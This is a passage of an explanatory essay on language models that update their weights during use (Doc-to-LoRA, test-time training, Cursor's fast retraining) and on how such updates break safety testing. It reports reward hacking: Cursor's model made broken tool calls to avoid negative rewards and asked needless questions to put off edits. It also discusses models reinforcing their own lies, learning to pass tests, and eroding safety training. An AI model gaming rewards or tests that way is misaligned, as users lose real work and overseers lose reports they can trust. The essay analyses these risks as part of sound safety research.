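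At a length of 128,000 tokens, a model with an inner loop and 3 billion weights predicted the text of books slightly better than one with full attention, and processed it 2.7 times as fast. A similar model without the inner loop's updates did worst of all those tested. But a text of that length involves only about 128 inner steps, far fewer than the billion in Pope's second condition.

The method is bad at remembering exact details. When the researchers hid a passcode in 128,000 tokens of other text, the model found it 6 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for full attention.

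### Turning a document into a weight change

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to change a model's weights during use without taking any gradient steps at that point. A second network, trained beforehand, reads a document and produces a weight change for the model. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in its context window.

The weight change is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a compact way of storing an adjustment to a large table of weights:

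new weights = original weights + scale × B × A

B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If the original table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a full adjustment takes a million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain 16,000 numbers in total.

To produce the adjustment, the first model processes the document once, and the second network turns the resulting activations into an A and a B for each layer. The second network is trained using two copies of the first model, one with the document in its context and the other with only the weight change. Gradient descent adjusts the second network to reduce the difference between the two copies' probabilities for each possible next token. If the copy with the document gives "Tuesday" a probability of 90 percent and the other gives it 30 percent, training pushes the 30 toward 90, whether or not Tuesday is the right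 answer.

On a standard reading test, a model with 2 billion weights scored 82.5 percent as high when the passage was encoded in a weight change as when it was in the prompt. Producing the change took less than a second, while training the model on generated questions about the passage took more than 100 seconds and worked less well. On longer documents, the model reached 86 percent of the comparison score on one test and around half on two others.

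The change can also damage unrelated knowledge. Charakorn and colleagues had the model absorb only a sentence telling it that it was a useful assistant, then asked it general questions. It scored 0.096 out of 1, compared with 0.201 when the sentence was in its context instead. They suspect that the second network had learned to treat every question as being about the document, because every question in its training was.

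### What the updates improve

Neither method scores the model's conduct. Doc-to-LoRA aims to make the changed model behave as it would have with the document in its context, so a perfect update would also reproduce any bad behavior the document would have caused. In a summary of its own work, Mythos 5 called a real person a "persona". If developers had turned that summary into a weight change, even a perfect conversion would have produced a model that acted as if it had just read the summary.

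The same property could be useful when the document is good. Charakorn and colleagues suggest using the method for safety instructions, which normally have to stay in the context window. That might help with rules that disappear after repeated summarizing, but only if someone had written them down.

Test-time training rewards accurate prediction of the current text. If the text is a record of an agent cheating, the loss falls as the model comes to expect cheating. A person can expect cheating without wanting to cheat. But as Byrnes points out in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a language model that has only learned to predict text outputs whatever it expects to come next. Later training weakens this link between expectation and behavior, but he thinks most of a model's inclinations still come from prediction.

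Tandon and colleagues' model also trains on its own output, taking a gradient step each time it has written a full batch. If it samples tokens from its own probabilities, these steps cancel out on average over everything it might have written. In any single run, though, they make the text it did write more likely, including any lies, since the loss has no penalty for lying.

So these methods make correction frequent again and restore at least part of its reach, but they train toward a different objective. This training could even undo earlier corrections. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports that the safety training of several open models was fragile when their weights changed during use.

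### Weight updates in deployed models

General-purpose models don't seem to update their weights during everyday use yet. Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that no lab had released one that updates itself through ordinary use. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues say in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that memory features are already widespread, but that changing weights after deployment is still being researched.

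In another example, from November 2026, the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an open model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them without gradient descent after receiving its graded answers to practice math problems. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not carry over between sessions.

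The strongest models therefore probably still had frozen weights between releases in late 2026. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies reveal little about how often they update a model, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, is a partial exception. By March 2026 it was turning users' reactions into rewards, retraining its Composer model on them, and releasing a new version every five hours. The weights are fixed within each version, so this is the usual release cycle at a much faster pace. In a post about another of its models, Cursor called its frequent releases unusual and said most providers release a new model every few months.

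This comes much closer to what the critics need, because the reward concerns what the model does for its users. According to a daily.dev summary of Cursor's results, users kept the model's edits 2.28 percent more often and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. But the model also learned to make broken tool calls, which let it avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Gradient descent was improving the score Cursor had given it, but Cursor still had to notice that the score was rewarding the wrong things.

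### Models that shape their own training data

When a model trains on records of its own work, its behavior helps determine what it later learns. The same would be true of an agent that used test-time training and chose what it read.

Pope accepts that progress could become very fast if AIs do AI research or refine their own training data. He considers the second route riskier, arguing that models get their values mostly from data, whereas a better optimizer would hardly affect how nice a model is. Models that repeatedly refine their own data could therefore drift away from values that people can live with.

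He still considers the risk manageable. The direct effects should be fairly predictable, because he thinks training mostly carries over to similar situations. Developers already train on hugely varied internet text, and current methods wouldn't work if some small part of it could easily ruin a model's alignment. Researchers can also study these loops in existing systems. And he doubts that a model could get very far in a new field without running experiments to gather new data, or that refining data would release nearly as much unused learning as culture did.

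The argument about internet text is weaker for a model that keeps learning during deployment. Internet text is a broad mixture, mostly written by people, while a model's own records may be much narrower. The experiment with insecure code showed that training on narrow data can have broad effects.

Pope himself says that indirect effects may be harder to predict, especially over many rounds in which models train on the output of earlier models. Suppose, for illustration, that a bad habit appears in 1 percent of a model's outputs, and each round of training on those outputs makes it 5 percent more common. After one round it appears in 1.05 percent of outputs, an increase few reviewers would notice, but after 50 rounds it appears in more than 11 percent.

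### Testing a system that keeps changing

Belrose and Pope argue that AI is easy to control, partly because developers can repeat experiments on a model, resetting it each time so that it can't adapt. Byrnes replies that this works for language models but would not work for the kind of AI he expects to matter most, which would learn more like a brain.

In a brain, changing the connections is part of thinking. If someone spends ten minutes on a hard science question, what she works out in the first five minutes permanently changes her brain, and she needs those changes to make progress in the next five. Byrnes argues that once an AI whose weights changed in this way had done anything at all, even read the morning newspaper, all the earlier experiments on it would be open to question.

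It would also be harder to control such an AI by controlling what it sees, because it could learn by thinking, just as a person can work out something important about string theory while lying in bed staring into space. Byrnes claims only that evidence from language models wouldn't show that brain-like AI was easy to control, not that controlling it would be impossible.

Developers could still save a copy of the weights and run as many experiments on it as they liked. The results would be repeatable, but they would describe the saved copy and not the deployed version, which would keep changing.

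Much of today's safety testing has the same weakness, because it assumes the model people use is the one evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. In this example, frequent gradient steps change the weights and weaken the behavior that earlier training produced.

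Yejin Choi, one of Tandon's coauthors, has raised the same concern. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes her as saying that if models keep learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore."

Testing each new version would help, but thorough tests take time. AISI's analysis of the Mythos 5 incident came out at least 12 weeks after the test, and a company releasing a model every five hours would have released about 400 versions in that time. Automatic tests could be fast enough, but if the model also learned from them, it might learn to pass the tests rather than to behave well.

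The Oxford group suggests keeping the weights responsible for safe behavior separate from those that learn. Tandon and colleagues do a simple version of this by freezing some layers, but their aim is to protect knowledge, and nobody yet knows how to confine a model's safe behavior to one set of weights. The software can store each Doc-to-LoRA change separately and remove it, which makes these changes easier to undo than one that blends lessons from millions of users into the main weights.

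Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study how a system's behavior develops over many sessions, by giving it simulated experiences before release and forecasting how it will change afterward. They would start with current systems, because an agent with a memory file can also change its behavior after passing its tests, even if its weights stay fixed.
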